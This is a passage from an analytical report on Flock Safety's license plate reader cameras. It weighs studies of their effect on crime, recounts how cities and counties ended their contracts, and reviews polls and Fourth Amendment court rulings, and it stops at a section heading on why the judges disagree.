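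Flock's two estimates are hard to reconcile. The company says at least 40% of the country's crime happens in its customers' territories. If it helped with 20% of the cases solved there, it helped with roughly 8% of solved cases nationally. Flock notes that most reported crimes go unsolved, so 8% of solved cases is probably less than 5% of reported crimes. Yet the company had claimed 10% two years earlier, when its network was smaller.

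Independent evidence is limited. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examined Charlotte, North Carolina, after the city installed nearly 100 fixed readers of an earlier generation. Police solved more car thefts and robberies afterward, particularly where the readers were concentrated, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the study accounted for other differences between cases.

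The largest study so far is a working paper released in August 2026 by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, former police officers who are now criminologists at the University of South Carolina. They compared 216 agencies that installed Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023 with 3,108 that did not. Flock supplied the installation data but did not fund the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026).

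Mourtgos and Adams found that the share of car thefts cleared by arrest rose about 16% after the cameras were installed. They wrote in City Journal that police nationally cleared 8.2% of car thefts by arrest in 2023. A 16% rise from that level would bring the rate to about 9.5%, or 13 more solved cases per 1,000 thefts. But the rise began about three months before the cameras went live, so the cameras cannot explain all of it. Mourtgos and Adams note that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft.

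Clearance rates in Atlanta, Flock's home city, improved little between 2021 and 2025. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta's network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) compared FBI data for the two years. The clearance rate for robbery was almost unchanged at about 25%, the rate for car theft rose from 9.9% to 10.2%, and the rate for homicide fell from 53.4% to 48%.

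The police chief had given a much higher 2025 homicide clearance rate, 77.55%, and the department did not explain the difference. Dave Wilkinson, who heads the Atlanta Police Foundation, told a council committee that the city's murders "are mostly all solved through the camera network." He could be right even if the clearance rate has not risen, because detectives may now use cameras in cases they would once have solved with witnesses or other evidence.

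These figures do not show that plate readers fail to help solve crimes, though. Most of the 28,000 cameras are ordinary video cameras, and the number of Flock readers in the city is not public. There is also no comparison city to show whether Atlanta's clearance rates would have fallen further without the cameras.

### Whether the cameras reduce crime

Crime has been falling across the United States, so it will probably fall in a city that installs cameras even if the cameras do nothing. The FBI's preliminary figures show violent crime down 9.3% in 2025, and car theft, which surged after 2019, has also dropped. Suppose car thefts fall 15% in the year after a city installs cameras, but also fall 12% in similar cities without them. The cameras would then account for only about three of the 15 percentage points. Cities also tend to buy cameras when crime is unusually high, and crime often comes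 down from a peak on its own.

Flock and its supporters often ignore this problem. The investment firm a16z, which has a stake in Flock, cites declines in crime of 20% or more in Las Vegas as evidence that the company's tools work. Flock promoted results from San Marino, a small city near Los Angeles, where residential burglaries fell from 32 in the first five months of 2020 to seven in the same months of 2021. Forbes reporters Farivar and Brewster looked at a longer period and found that burglaries had risen overall since the cameras arrived.

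Property crime in San Francisco was already down 33% from a year earlier when the city had installed only 100 of its 400 planned cameras, according to the city's *San Francisco's new public safety camera technology delivering early results*. *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), by the local advocacy group GrowSF, traces the sharpest fall in break-ins to September 2023, when police began an operation against organized theft crews. It also reports that thefts from vehicles fell 78% in San Francisco from 2022 to 2025, compared with 37% statewide. Something local evidently helped, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of the police operation.

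Opponents can also read too much into a change in crime after a camera policy changes. Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026) reported that car thefts fell after Denver turned its cameras off. Garry's List, an advocacy blog, reported the opposite for Richmond, California, in *Richmond Cut Its Crime Cameras. Car Thefts Jumped 33%*. Neither change proves much without a comparison group.

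The studies with the strongest designs are also the oldest, two randomized trials from the early 2010s of license plate readers mounted on patrol cars. One sent the cars to places with many car thefts and found no detectable effect on theft. In the other, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), police recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests, but theft did not fall. These results may not apply to Flock's cameras, which stay in one place and monitor a road around the clock.

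In *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader*, Shjarback and Sarkos (2025) studied a system more like Flock's. Atlantic City, New Jersey, which is on an island, put fixed readers at every way in and out. Shootings, car thefts and property crime fell afterward, but violent crime as a whole did not. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* points out that the city started another crime-fighting program in the same month. It is therefore hard to know which of the two helped.

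Mourtgos and Adams avoided some of these problems by studying many agencies that installed cameras at different times. They found that car theft fell about 11% in the first year relative to agencies without cameras. Other property crime did not fall as much, as one would expect if the cameras deterred car thieves in particular.

West (2026) makes the most detailed criticism, in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*. West works for the Institute for Justice, which is suing cities over plate readers, but he bases his objections on tables in the paper he criticizes. Those tables show that thefts in the agencies that bought cameras were already falling, relative to the other agencies, in the four months before installation.

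The 11% result also depends on giving more weight to agencies with more car theft. If agencies are weighted equally or by population, the change in thefts is not statistically significant, according to Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026). Flock interprets this as a sign that its cameras help most where theft is worst. That is possible, but thefts in those places also had the most room to fall as the wave of Kia and Hyundai thefts inspired by social media died down.

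The paper also estimates that the ratio of car thefts to other property crimes fell by 5.2%. This smaller estimate is probably more reliable because agencies with and without cameras had similar trends in the ratio before installation. In a city with 1,000 car thefts a year and no change in other property crime, it would mean about 52 fewer thefts, compared with 110 fewer under the 11% estimate.

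The paper found no overall improvement in the recovery of stolen cars, although police found recovered cars about six hours sooner. Yet in Flock's survey, 42% of the agencies that answered the question said Flock was involved in at least half of their recoveries. One explanation is that the cameras mostly find cars that would have turned up anyway.

### What police chiefs and critics say

Police chiefs who want to keep the cameras usually point to arrests. Richard Holland, the police chief of Hempstead Village on Long Island, said his department's stolen-vehicle arrest rates had tripled (Vesey, 2026, *Eyes on the Road*). That is plausible because the cameras are best at finding listed cars, but the Arizona trial showed that more arrests do not always mean fewer thefts. A police spokesperson in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, was more cautious, saying the department had not done the statistical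 work to link the technology to property crime figures (KORN Radio, *License plate imaging helps solve theft cases*).

Critics question whether the cameras' benefits justify their cost and the loss of privacy. Kelsea Bond, an Atlanta councilmember, said that a city spending tens of millions of dollars a year on surveillance should at least find out whether it helps solve cases. In Columbia, Missouri, police linked their Flock system to 69 arrests, ABC 17 News reported. The city had spent nearly $585,000 to launch the system, or about $8,500 per arrest, though the cameras also produced 52 investigative leads.

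Some skeptics still oppose a ban. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that it would be as foolish to assume the cameras work as to ban them. The columnist Justin Fox supports police cameras and expects Flock's to deter some crime. But in *Please don't let Flock turn you against police cameras* (2026), he notes that the evidence for speed cameras is much better, with dozens of studies finding less speeding and fewer crashes.

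### What a convincing trial would look like

West says it is unrealistic to randomly assign police departments to have plate readers or go without. A trial could instead randomize the order in which cities get them. Suppose a state pays for cameras in 60 cities but can install them in only 30 a year. It could draw lots to decide which cities go first, and researchers could compare the two groups during the first year. Both groups would have wanted cameras, and the random draw would make their earlier crime trends similar on average.

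The researchers should commit to their outcomes and weighting in advance, and use crime records rather than police estimates of how much the cameras helped. To have a good chance of detecting a 5% fall in car thefts, a trial would need about 6,000 thefts in each group if the groups otherwise differed only by chance, and more in practice because real cities vary more than that.

More than three-quarters of the agencies in Flock's survey said they help neighboring departments at least monthly. Because Flock's network is shared, cities still waiting for cameras could benefit from their neighbors' cameras, which would make the measured effect too small. Assigning cameras by lot to whole regions instead of single cities would reduce this problem.

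A large evaluation may already exist. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* describes a fixed-reader study that 93 agencies in 27 states had agreed to join. The institute marks the project as completed in June 2024 but lists no publications from it.

Many cities dropped Flock over privacy rather than because of a change in crime, so researchers could compare their car thefts with those in similar cities that kept the cameras. They would have to treat cities like Denver separately, because Denver replaced Flock with Axon, according to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*.

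## How cities and counties ended their contracts

Several of the cities and counties that dropped Flock said its cameras had helped their police solve crimes. They ended their contracts because they could not control who else searched their license plate records, or because residents had stopped trusting the system. Better evidence about the cameras' effect on car theft would probably not have changed many of these votes.

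### How a contract ends

A resident's public records request can lead a city to end its contract. In Pflugerville, Texas, near Austin, Sam Aly filed one and learned that hundreds of outside police agencies had been searching the city's license plate scans for months, according to *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026). The city manager had staff cover the camera lenses and shut the system down. On August 25, 2026, the city council voted unanimously to end the contract.

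As in Capitola, California, most of the 1.6 million searches were probably national searches for cars that had never been near the city, so they were probably less alarming than they sound.

The argument then usually moves to a public meeting. The city council in Oxford, Ohio, considered a recommendation to keep its Flock contract with added safeguards but voted 6–1 on August 18 to terminate it, according to WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026). Councilmember Bill Snavely praised Oxford's police and said the concern was how other departments would use the data.

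Some contracts can end without a council vote. The Institute for Justice (2026) keeps a database of plate reader contracts that local governments have ended. It lists 30 for the first three weeks of October 2026, and a police chief, sheriff or mayor made the decision in at least 10 of those cases. A month earlier, the police chief of Martinsville, Virginia, decided to let his city's contract expire, saying "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system."

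Of the 30 October exits, 21 were early terminations. In seven cases the government chose not to renew, and in two it cut the money from the next year's budget. Waiting for a contract to expire is simpler but can take a long time. Richmond, Virginia, announced in October that it would not renew a contract that runs until July 2027. Manitowoc, Wisconsin, also has a contract that runs into 2027 but had its cameras deactivated in September.

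Because Flock owns the cameras, a city normally waits for the company to collect them. Commissioners in Davidson County, North Carolina, voted on August 24 to remove all 25 of the sheriff's cameras. They said the cameras would be off the next day and Flock would pick them up within 30 days, according to WHQR's *Davidson County commissioners vote to terminate Flock camera contract* (2026).

Some places cover the lenses in the meantime, which lets residents see that a camera is not recording. Lincoln Park, a Detroit suburb, put black plastic bags over its cameras while the city council considered what to do, according to a photo caption in Primack's story on the layoffs.

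### What the contracts allow and cost

Some customers can end their contracts by giving notice. Midland, Texas, gave Flock 60 days' notice and Manvel, near Houston, gave 30, according to the Institute for Justice.

Leaving early may also cost money. *From an $8.3 billion valuation to mass layoffs* (Overcash, 2026) reports that after Texas paused state funding for the cameras, Flock offered to let some customers there leave without penalties if the money did not return. That implies that other customers might have to pay. Abington Township, near Philadelphia, is trying to leave early by arguing that Flock breached the contract through data leaks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the township succeeds, it presumably will not owe Flock for the remaining months.

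The contracts are small expenses for most local governments, which made the cameras easy for towns to try and makes them easy to give up. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its contracts "easy money to cut." A second Abington contract, which expired in August, cost $9,225 a year. Hillsborough, North Carolina, agreed to pay about $81,500 for installation and two years of use, according to the town.

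Hillsborough backed out of its contract while workers were still installing the cameras. Town leaders had reread the contract and worried that its wording might let Flock disclose the town's data. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Boston's police department and the ACLU of Massachusetts objected to similar wording. Flock's standard terms gave the company a "worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free" license to disclose a police agency's data for "investigative purposes." This appears to conflict with Flock's assurance that customers alone decide who sees their data.

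### Denver

In May 2025, Denver's city council rejected a $666,000 extension of the city's Flock contract over privacy concerns, Overcash writes. The city did not stop using Flock until February 2026, according to Axios. It then signed a one-year, $150,000 contract for plate readers with Axon, the company that makes Tasers and many police body cameras. The new deal came with rules on how long the city keeps data and when it can share information with federal authorities.

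The smaller sum does not show that Axon is cheaper, because the two deals may have covered different periods and different numbers of cameras.

Langley told NPR that Denver's choice of Axon puzzled him because residents had worried about data reaching immigration agents, and Axon "works with ICE." Axon holds several multimillion-dollar contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, for products including body cameras and Tasers. But the city's main worry was who could search its plate reads, and selling Tasers to federal agents does not let them search those records.

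### Tempe

Tempe, Arizona, ended its $80,000 contract on August 26, 2026, although its monthly audits had found no misuse, Gioino reported. Earlier that month, the city had stopped automatically sharing data with other police agencies and launched a public website about its use of the cameras.

Mayor Corey Woods said the cameras had helped the police but that "the risk of misuse is too great." A clean audit could not rule out that risk because it covers only past searches. Councilmember Bobby Nichols objected on principle, so no audit result could have answered his objection. He said the city should use such tools only if they are "narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, which is the test US courts apply to laws that restrict fundamental rights.

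The cameras stopped collecting data but stayed up until Flock could remove them. Tempe said it would not look for another vendor. A Flock spokesperson replied that cases would take longer to solve and that crime victims might wait longer, or indefinitely, for justice. This is probably true of some cases, and Woods did not deny it.

Cave Creek ended its contract three hours later but gave a different main reason. Town officials concluded that they could not guarantee residents' privacy once outside agencies could search the town's data. Someone had also stolen one of the town's cameras from an intersection, and the town had taken down the rest for safekeeping.

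### New Hanover County

New Hanover County, North Carolina, signed a two-year, $219,000 contract in early 2025 for 20 plate readers and eight live video cameras. Federal money paid for the first part. Commissioners later said they had not known the contract's details, according to WHQR's *NHC Chairwoman says comprehensive review needed before additional county funding* (2026). They learned the details in August 2026, when local news coverage brought dozens of protesters to a board meeting.

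On September 8, New Hanover County's commissioners voted 4–0 to cancel the county's contract for plate readers, according to WHQR's *New Hanover County commissioners unanimously vote to cancel contract* (2026). A fifth commissioner attended remotely and could not vote. Rob Zapple, a Democrat, would have preferred a pause while the county wrote rules for the cameras. Dane Scalise, the Republican who made the motion, wanted to cancel until better safeguards existed. He cited a deputy's misuse in neighboring Brunswick County and said the local sheriff was not at fault.

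The board voted with no publicly available figure for the cost of ending the contract. The contract had only months left, so the cancellation mostly brought forward a decision the county would soon have faced.

The county kept its eight video cameras, which can pan, tilt and zoom in real time. These are in some ways more intrusive than plate readers, but they do not appear to be part of Flock's plate reader network, which worried the commissioners most. Stephanie Walker, a Democrat, said that "you don't know who's got" the data or what they are using it for. The vote also did not affect plate readers that the State Highway Patrol or other agencies run in the county.

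### The vote in League City

The council in League City, a Houston suburb of about 120,000 people, let residents decide whether to keep the city's 55 cameras. On November 3, 2026, 25,436 residents (54%) voted against the cameras and 21,673 voted for them, according to unofficial results in *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival, 2026). The vote was advisory, but the council had already passed a resolution to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of the certified result.

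The ballot question asked whether police should keep using "automated license plate reader cameras at fixed locations on public roadways," without naming Flock. Replacing Flock's cameras with another company's would therefore go against the result, although using readers mounted on patrol cars might not.

York, Maine, also voted against plate readers that month, according to Lipton's *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (2026). Lipton, who writes for EFF, describes "a couple" of communities voting on the issue, so Wilkins's account of numerous local referendums is probably exaggerated.

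### Places that kept their cameras

La Mesa, a city east of San Diego, renewed its Flock contract despite strong public opposition, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Can Reportedly Access Flock Surveillance Cameras*. A few weeks later, someone wrecked two of the cameras.

Other places, such as Gwinnett County, Georgia, kept the cameras but tightened their own rules to prevent misuse. The police keep a tool they value, but these rules do little to limit searches by other agencies.

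Chatham County, North Carolina, canceled its Flock contract, but Pittsboro, a town in the county, continued with the company, according to ABC11's *Flock cameras use to get second look as privacy concerns grow*.

Austin ended its contract in June 2025. In May 2026, Mayor Kirk Watson, a Democrat, said the technology could have helped police more quickly find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree, Axios reported.

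### How many governments left

Three groups that oppose the cameras or want courts to limit their use keep lists of cities and counties that have ended their contracts. DeFlock campaigns to remove every camera. Secure Justice is an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California. The Institute for Justice is suing two cities over their plate readers. Each group has a reason to look hard for ended contracts, and none subtracts new contracts from its total.

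| Count | List | What it includes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | DeFlock, in Axios | Ended or rejected contracts and deactivated cameras | July to mid-August 2026 |
| About 100 | DeFlock, in NPR | Canceled or rejected contracts and deactivated cameras | Up to late August 2026; no start date given |
| 214 | Secure Justice, in TechSpot | Cities and counties that dropped Flock | 2021 to about the end of August 2026 |
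| 284 | Institute for Justice | Canceled or non-renewed plate reader contracts, excluding pauses and changes of vendor | Start of 2025 to October 22, 2026 |
| Nearly 300 | Secure Justice, in Overcash | State and local governments that canceled or did not renew Flock agreements | January to early December 2026 |

DeFlock's counts of 23 and about 100, made a week apart, cover different periods. The lower count starts in July, while the higher one seems to cover everything on the list. DeFlock was also missing many exits. A week or two later, Secure Justice counted about twice as many exits. It counted 90 in August alone, four times as many as in July.

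The figure of "nearly 300" cancellations comes from two different counts. WIRED used Secure Justice's count, which starts in January 2026. WSB-TV's *Flock lays off 391 employees after nearly 300 agencies cancel* (2026) uses the Institute for Justice's count of more than 280, which starts in January 2025 and excludes cities like Denver that changed vendors.

None of the lists is exact. The Institute for Justice's list has separate September and October entries for Newburgh, New York, that seem to describe the same decision. It also includes governments that canceled before the cameras were in use. These problems are too small to change the overall pattern.

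Exits seem to have slowed after August. Secure Justice had counted 165 for 2026 by about the end of that month. A total of nearly 300 by early December would mean about 135 more, or roughly 45 a month, half of August's pace. That is still much faster than from 2021 to 2025, when the group counted 49 exits in five years.

Each government that ended its contract counts once, whether it had a handful of cameras or 150, as El Paso, Texas, did. Some left because of state decisions. Panama City, Florida, ended its contract after the state ruled that the cameras had to come off state rights-of-way.

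One exit can also lead to others, because it leaves the remaining police agencies with fewer cameras to search. Richmond's mayor gave this as a reason for leaving, calling the system "less useful" after other local governments had stopped using it. Neighboring Henrico County voted to leave the same month.

### Langley's seven new customers for each one lost

Langley told NPR in August that by the end of the year Flock would have added seven times as many customers as it had lost. He and a company spokesperson gave other reporters a ratio of ten to one that month.

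If nearly 300 governments left in 2026, gaining seven new customers for each one lost would require about 2,100 new customers, a large number for a company that says it serves 5,000 to 6,000 communities. It may be possible if most of them are businesses and homeowners' associations, which Langley's wording allows. But almost half of the exits that Secure Justice counted for the year came after the end of August, so the forecast was probably out of date by December.

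Langley's claim and the critics' lists can both be accurate, because Flock could lose hundreds of governments and still end the year with more customers than it started with.

### Why opposition crossed party lines

In February, Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) linked the early exits to President Trump's immigration crackdown, which mostly worries people on the left. The August reports of officers stalking women gave people of any party a reason to object.

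Conservatives also had reasons for concern. Catherine Crump, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed to reports that federal agents had used the cameras to identify people at a gun show, and to the Texas abortion search, according to TechSpot (2026). People on either side of the debates over guns and abortion can see how a government they distrust might use the database against them.

Chris Elliott, a commissioner in Davidson County, said he trusted the sheriff's staff but that "anybody can be elected." That concern applies whichever party holds office, which may explain why so many of the votes were lopsided. Lago Vista, a Texas town that Trump won by 20 points in 2024, ended its contract by a unanimous vote.

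By the fall, the cameras were an issue in the midterm elections. William Lawrence, a Democratic nominee for Congress in Michigan, called them "the most un-American thing I can imagine," according to PBS. His Republican opponent, Tom Barrett, was already co-sponsoring a bill to stop federal agencies from using them.

Support for the cameras crosses party lines too. Trump said he liked them, and law enforcement groups defended them.

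### DeFlock's map and Ring's advertisement

Most people drive past the cameras without noticing them, but DeFlock's online map showed residents how many were near their homes. Matthew Guariglia of EFF told NPR that Flock, rather than its rivals, became the main target partly because of its visibility. Once people know what the cameras look like, he said, they realize how common they are.

The map had more than 77,000 plate readers in March 2026 and more than 130,000 by late August. Some of the growth came from new cameras, but most of it probably came from new volunteers. The August count exceeds Flock's own total because it includes other companies' cameras. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, took its camera locations from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers also edit.

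Flock was hostile to its critics at first. According to Stanley, it sent DeFlock's founder, Will Freeman, a letter threatening legal action, and lawyers from EFF put a stop to it. The company had also called critics "terrorists," according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock safety called its critics ‘terrorists.’* (2026), published when Flock began presenting itself as a defender of privacy. By late August, Langley was telling Fox News that the country needed "compromise" between privacy and safety.

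Ring's Super Bowl advertisement in February brought the subject to millions of people who had never heard of Flock. It showed Search Party, a feature that uses Ring's doorbell cameras to look for a lost dog. Many viewers found it creepy and realized the same method could find a person.

The ad did not involve Flock. In October 2025 the two companies had announced a separate project to help police request video from Ring owners through Flock's software. Ring and Flock canceled it after the ad, saying it would have taken more time and resources than expected. Ring said the project never went live and no video was shared. The timing suggests the public reaction also mattered, although neither company said so.

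Some of the cities that left around then had decided to do so before Ring did, though Gioino presents them as following it. Santa Cruz, one of the examples, had voted to leave in January. The ad more likely added to a movement that was already growing, and the biggest wave of exits came six months later.

### What the polls found

Polls in 2026 generally found that more Americans opposed the cameras than supported them. In a YouGov survey of 20,000 people, 46% opposed Flock's cameras in their communities and 38% supported them, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*. A year earlier, a majority had been in favor. TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras* reported in September that 47% of the public was opposed, and described this as "most Americans" although it is less than half.

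The National Policing Institute's *The public has an opinion on ALPR cameras* surveyed 1,435 adults and found that 54.4% opposed police use of plate readers in their community, while 34.6% supported it. *What the Flock?* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, also found that a majority opposed police use of Flock cameras, and that 61% of Americans had heard of them.

People can oppose the cameras in a poll and still not want them taken down. In the National Policing Institute's survey, nearly 60% favored keeping existing programs, according to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026). If the same people answered the questions about opposing the cameras and keeping existing programs, at least one in eight opposed the cameras but wanted to keep those programs. Many respondents said that more safeguards would increase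 their support.

Among people with an opinion, CivicScience found that 52% supported requiring a case number for every search and 43% supported canceling contracts. City councils heard mostly from residents who cared enough to attend a meeting, and those residents probably opposed the cameras more strongly than the general public did.

### Whether another vendor solves the problem

Axon has benefited from Flock's troubles. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that a "significant number" of police agencies wanted to switch to its plate readers, and he credited Axon's privacy controls. Axon declined to tell NPR how much business it had gained. The Institute for Justice leaves agencies that switch vendors out of its database, so it is hard to say how common switching is.

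Changing vendors can help a city that objects to Flock itself. The police chief of Menasha, Wisconsin, told his council that Flock's actions in other cities had "greatly diminished my trust in the company." Mountain View had an even better reason for distrust, because the statewide search was on without the police knowing. Changing vendors also takes a city's cameras out of Flock's national search and gives the city a chance to write stricter rules, as Denver did.

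Switching to another company's cameras does not help residents who object to the police recording everyone's movements. "You're just replacing one color of camera for another," Guariglia said. The new cameras still photograph every passing car, and an officer can still look up an ex-girlfriend's car. A few of the misuse cases that the Washington Post found involved Flock's competitors.

In Asheville, North Carolina, the city council voted to end its Flock contract, but critics noticed that the city had recently expanded its contract with Axon. The city had also accepted federal money for a "real-time intelligence center" that would use Axon's software. Jen Hampton, a local organizer, called the move "a total bait-and-switch," according to Cardinal & Pine. The city said it would not replace its 11 Flock cameras with Axon ones during a policy review. A councilmember's proposal for a formal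 moratorium on new plate readers failed because no one seconded it.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, considers such centers a bigger threat to privacy than plate readers alone, because they can combine license plate data with tools such as facial recognition and drones. The centers have drawn far less protest than the readers. A city that drops Flock's cameras and then builds such a center could end up watching its residents more closely than before.

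Some councils have also rejected plate readers from Flock's competitors. Englewood, Colorado, canceled its Flock contract in September and turned down a proposal to replace the cameras with Axon's. Albany, California, voted against Motorola plate readers three days before its Flock contract expired.

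## Court rulings, proposed laws and state funding

Judges can rule only on whether police broke the law by using the cameras, while a city council can drop them because residents dislike them. Most judges who have considered the legal question have sided with the police. A federal judge in Oklahoma ruled against them in October 2026. Her ruling binds no other court, but it came while appeals over the cameras were under way elsewhere.

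### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. To search a home, for example, police usually need a warrant, which a judge issues only if they show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. If a police action is not legally a "search", the amendment does not apply, and police need neither a warrant nor any suspicion. Most of the constitutional argument over Flock is about whether looking up a car's past movements counts as a search.

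Courts ask whether police intruded on something that people reasonably expect to be private. Drivers can expect little privacy in their license plates, since the law requires them to display them. The Supreme Court went further in *United States v. Knotts* (1983), holding that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their trips on public roads. Police in that case had hidden a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and followed the car that carried it. The Court left open whether "dragnet-type" surveillance would be different.

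In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements," even though many of those movements happen in public. Investigators had obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant, including 12,898 location points from about four months, or roughly 100 a day. Police had rarely followed anyone for months because it took so many officers, but phone records let them trace almost anyone's past movements cheaply.

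The justices added that they were not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* relies on this passage. Each Flock camera does work much like a security camera, but the searchable database works more like the phone records.

### Cameras, retention and the length of a search

In March 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Porter* that police in the Mississippi town of Gautier did not conduct a search when they used a plate reader. An officer had received an alert about a car linked to a man wanted for aggravated assault, stopped it and found an illegal machine gun. Gautier had at most ten cameras, which gave police only occasional sightings of a car, whereas a camera on every corner could let them follow it almost as closely as with a GPS tracker. The judges noted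 that the officer had received earlier alerts about the same car but had failed to find it in heavy traffic, which would have been unlikely if the system could follow it.

A shorter retention period gives police less history to search, but it does not make up for very dense coverage. In 2021 the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and three other states ruled against Baltimore police, who had hired planes to photograph about 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day. The police kept the images for 45 days. People appeared only as blurred dots, but officers could follow a dot to a house and work out who the person was.

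An officer can search a single day of stored records or everything available. Government lawyers have argued that a short enough request is not a search under the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected that argument for phone location data on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery had obtained two hours of a man's location data from Google, which logged his phone's location about every two minutes. The majority held that this was a search and that the Fourth Amendment applies even before police have collected a lot of data.

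It is unclear how far *Chatrie* applies beyond phones. People carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, while a plate reader records only cars on a road. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito stressed that the police had asked for data from a short period and that the search centered on a public place, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The point about public places is even stronger for plate readers. But the law firm Stevens & Lee concluded in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that courts now have little room to excuse a search because it covers a short period.

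### The Norfolk ruling

The most thorough ruling on Flock's cameras so far is *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued Norfolk, arguing that its 176 cameras together recorded so much of their lives that the system amounted to a search. In February 2025, Judge Mark Davis found the claim plausible enough to proceed. On January 27, 2026, after seeing the evidence, he ruled for the city.

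By then the two sides agreed that the cameras had photographed Schmidt's vehicle about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times in four and a half months. Those totals are lower than the ones in earlier accounts of the case. The plaintiffs still considered them too low because they left out photographs without a complete plate, while the city said they were too high because one camera sometimes photographed a car twice within seconds.

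Davis compared these numbers with the phone records in *Carpenter*. Norfolk's cameras made two or three complete matches of each plaintiff's plate per day, even though both plaintiffs were among the 5% of drivers photographed most often in the city. The phone records held 30 to 50 times as many data points. The 176 cameras stood in 75 clusters, since a busy intersection might have four, and Norfolk has about 1,700 miles of road, or 23 miles per cluster. On days when the cameras caught a plaintiff more than once, the sightings were typically 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart.

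The plaintiffs replied that police could fill the gaps with other information, such as doorbell videos or a model of likely routes. Davis rejected this argument, reasoning that the more work officers have to do to reconstruct a trip, the less the cameras themselves reveal. That seems right for a single trip, but three weeks of plate reads can still show a routine.

The ruling has two limits. Norfolk police had never looked up either plaintiff's plate outside the lawsuit, so Schmidt and Arrington could challenge the collection and storage of plate reads but not searches of them. Davis considered what a search could reveal, but he had no actual investigation to examine. He also based his decision on the system as it stood. He wrote that surveillance by plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but "not today" in Norfolk. In a footnote, he added that a city with a camera at every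 corner might get a different result.

Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which had ruled against Baltimore's surveillance planes. Their lawyers at the Institute for Justice, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* on April 13. A week later, the ACLU and EFF filed a brief supporting them, arguing that the cameras feed huge linked databases about people not suspected of a crime (ACLU, *Schmidt v. Norfolk*). The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* makes a similar case. The federal government had supported Norfolk in the lower court.

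The case is now before the Fourth Circuit. All these briefs predate the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie*, which came from the same court. The Fourth Circuit's judges had split 7–7 on whether obtaining two hours of phone data was a search. The Supreme Court sent *Chatrie* back to them to decide whether the police had a valid warrant, and they have scheduled an argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

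### The Oklahoma ruling

The Oklahoma case began in May 2026, when Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, saw a Mazda SUV with a California plate on a highway. He followed it and looked up the plate in Flock. As reasons he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation," although all he knew about the car was that it came from California, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). (Flock's coming case number rule is aimed at entries like these.)

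The search returned a month of records, with more than 50 sightings in several states. Alaniz stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, ostensibly for changing lanes without signaling. He questioned her about her travels while he kept reading the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional* (2026), which relies on reporting by 404 Media. He then searched the rental car and found evidence that prosecutors wanted to use against her.

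On October 1, Judge Sara Hill ruled that the Flock search had violated the Fourth Amendment. She called the network "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance." She wrote that people might expect a friend to mention seeing them drive past a store, but wouldn't expect a stranger to produce a log of everywhere their car had been for 30 days. The comparison is overstated, because 50 sightings in a month leave out most of the places a car has been.

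Hill threw out the Flock records and everything Alaniz found in the car. This is the usual remedy when police find evidence through an illegal search, and it can end a prosecution. The ruling does not require the sheriff's office to stop using Flock, and other judges can disagree with Hill.

Within two months of Hill's decision, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to exclude plate reader evidence against a man charged with taking a minor across state lines for sex. The man had cited Hill's decision, but Lewis wrote that the cameras provide only a "snapshot" of a car on a public road, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) in Newsweek. Judge Virginia Phillips had reached the same result in a federal court in California in September, before Hill ruled.

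Flock said Hill's ruling went against the weight of authority, including recent decisions in Oklahoma, and that it expected a higher court to overturn the ruling. The company is right about the weight of authority, but it is not a party to the case. An appeal is up to federal prosecutors, who generally have 30 days to file one. Newsweek's November 25 article repeats Flock's prediction but does not mention an appeal.

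### Why the judges disagree

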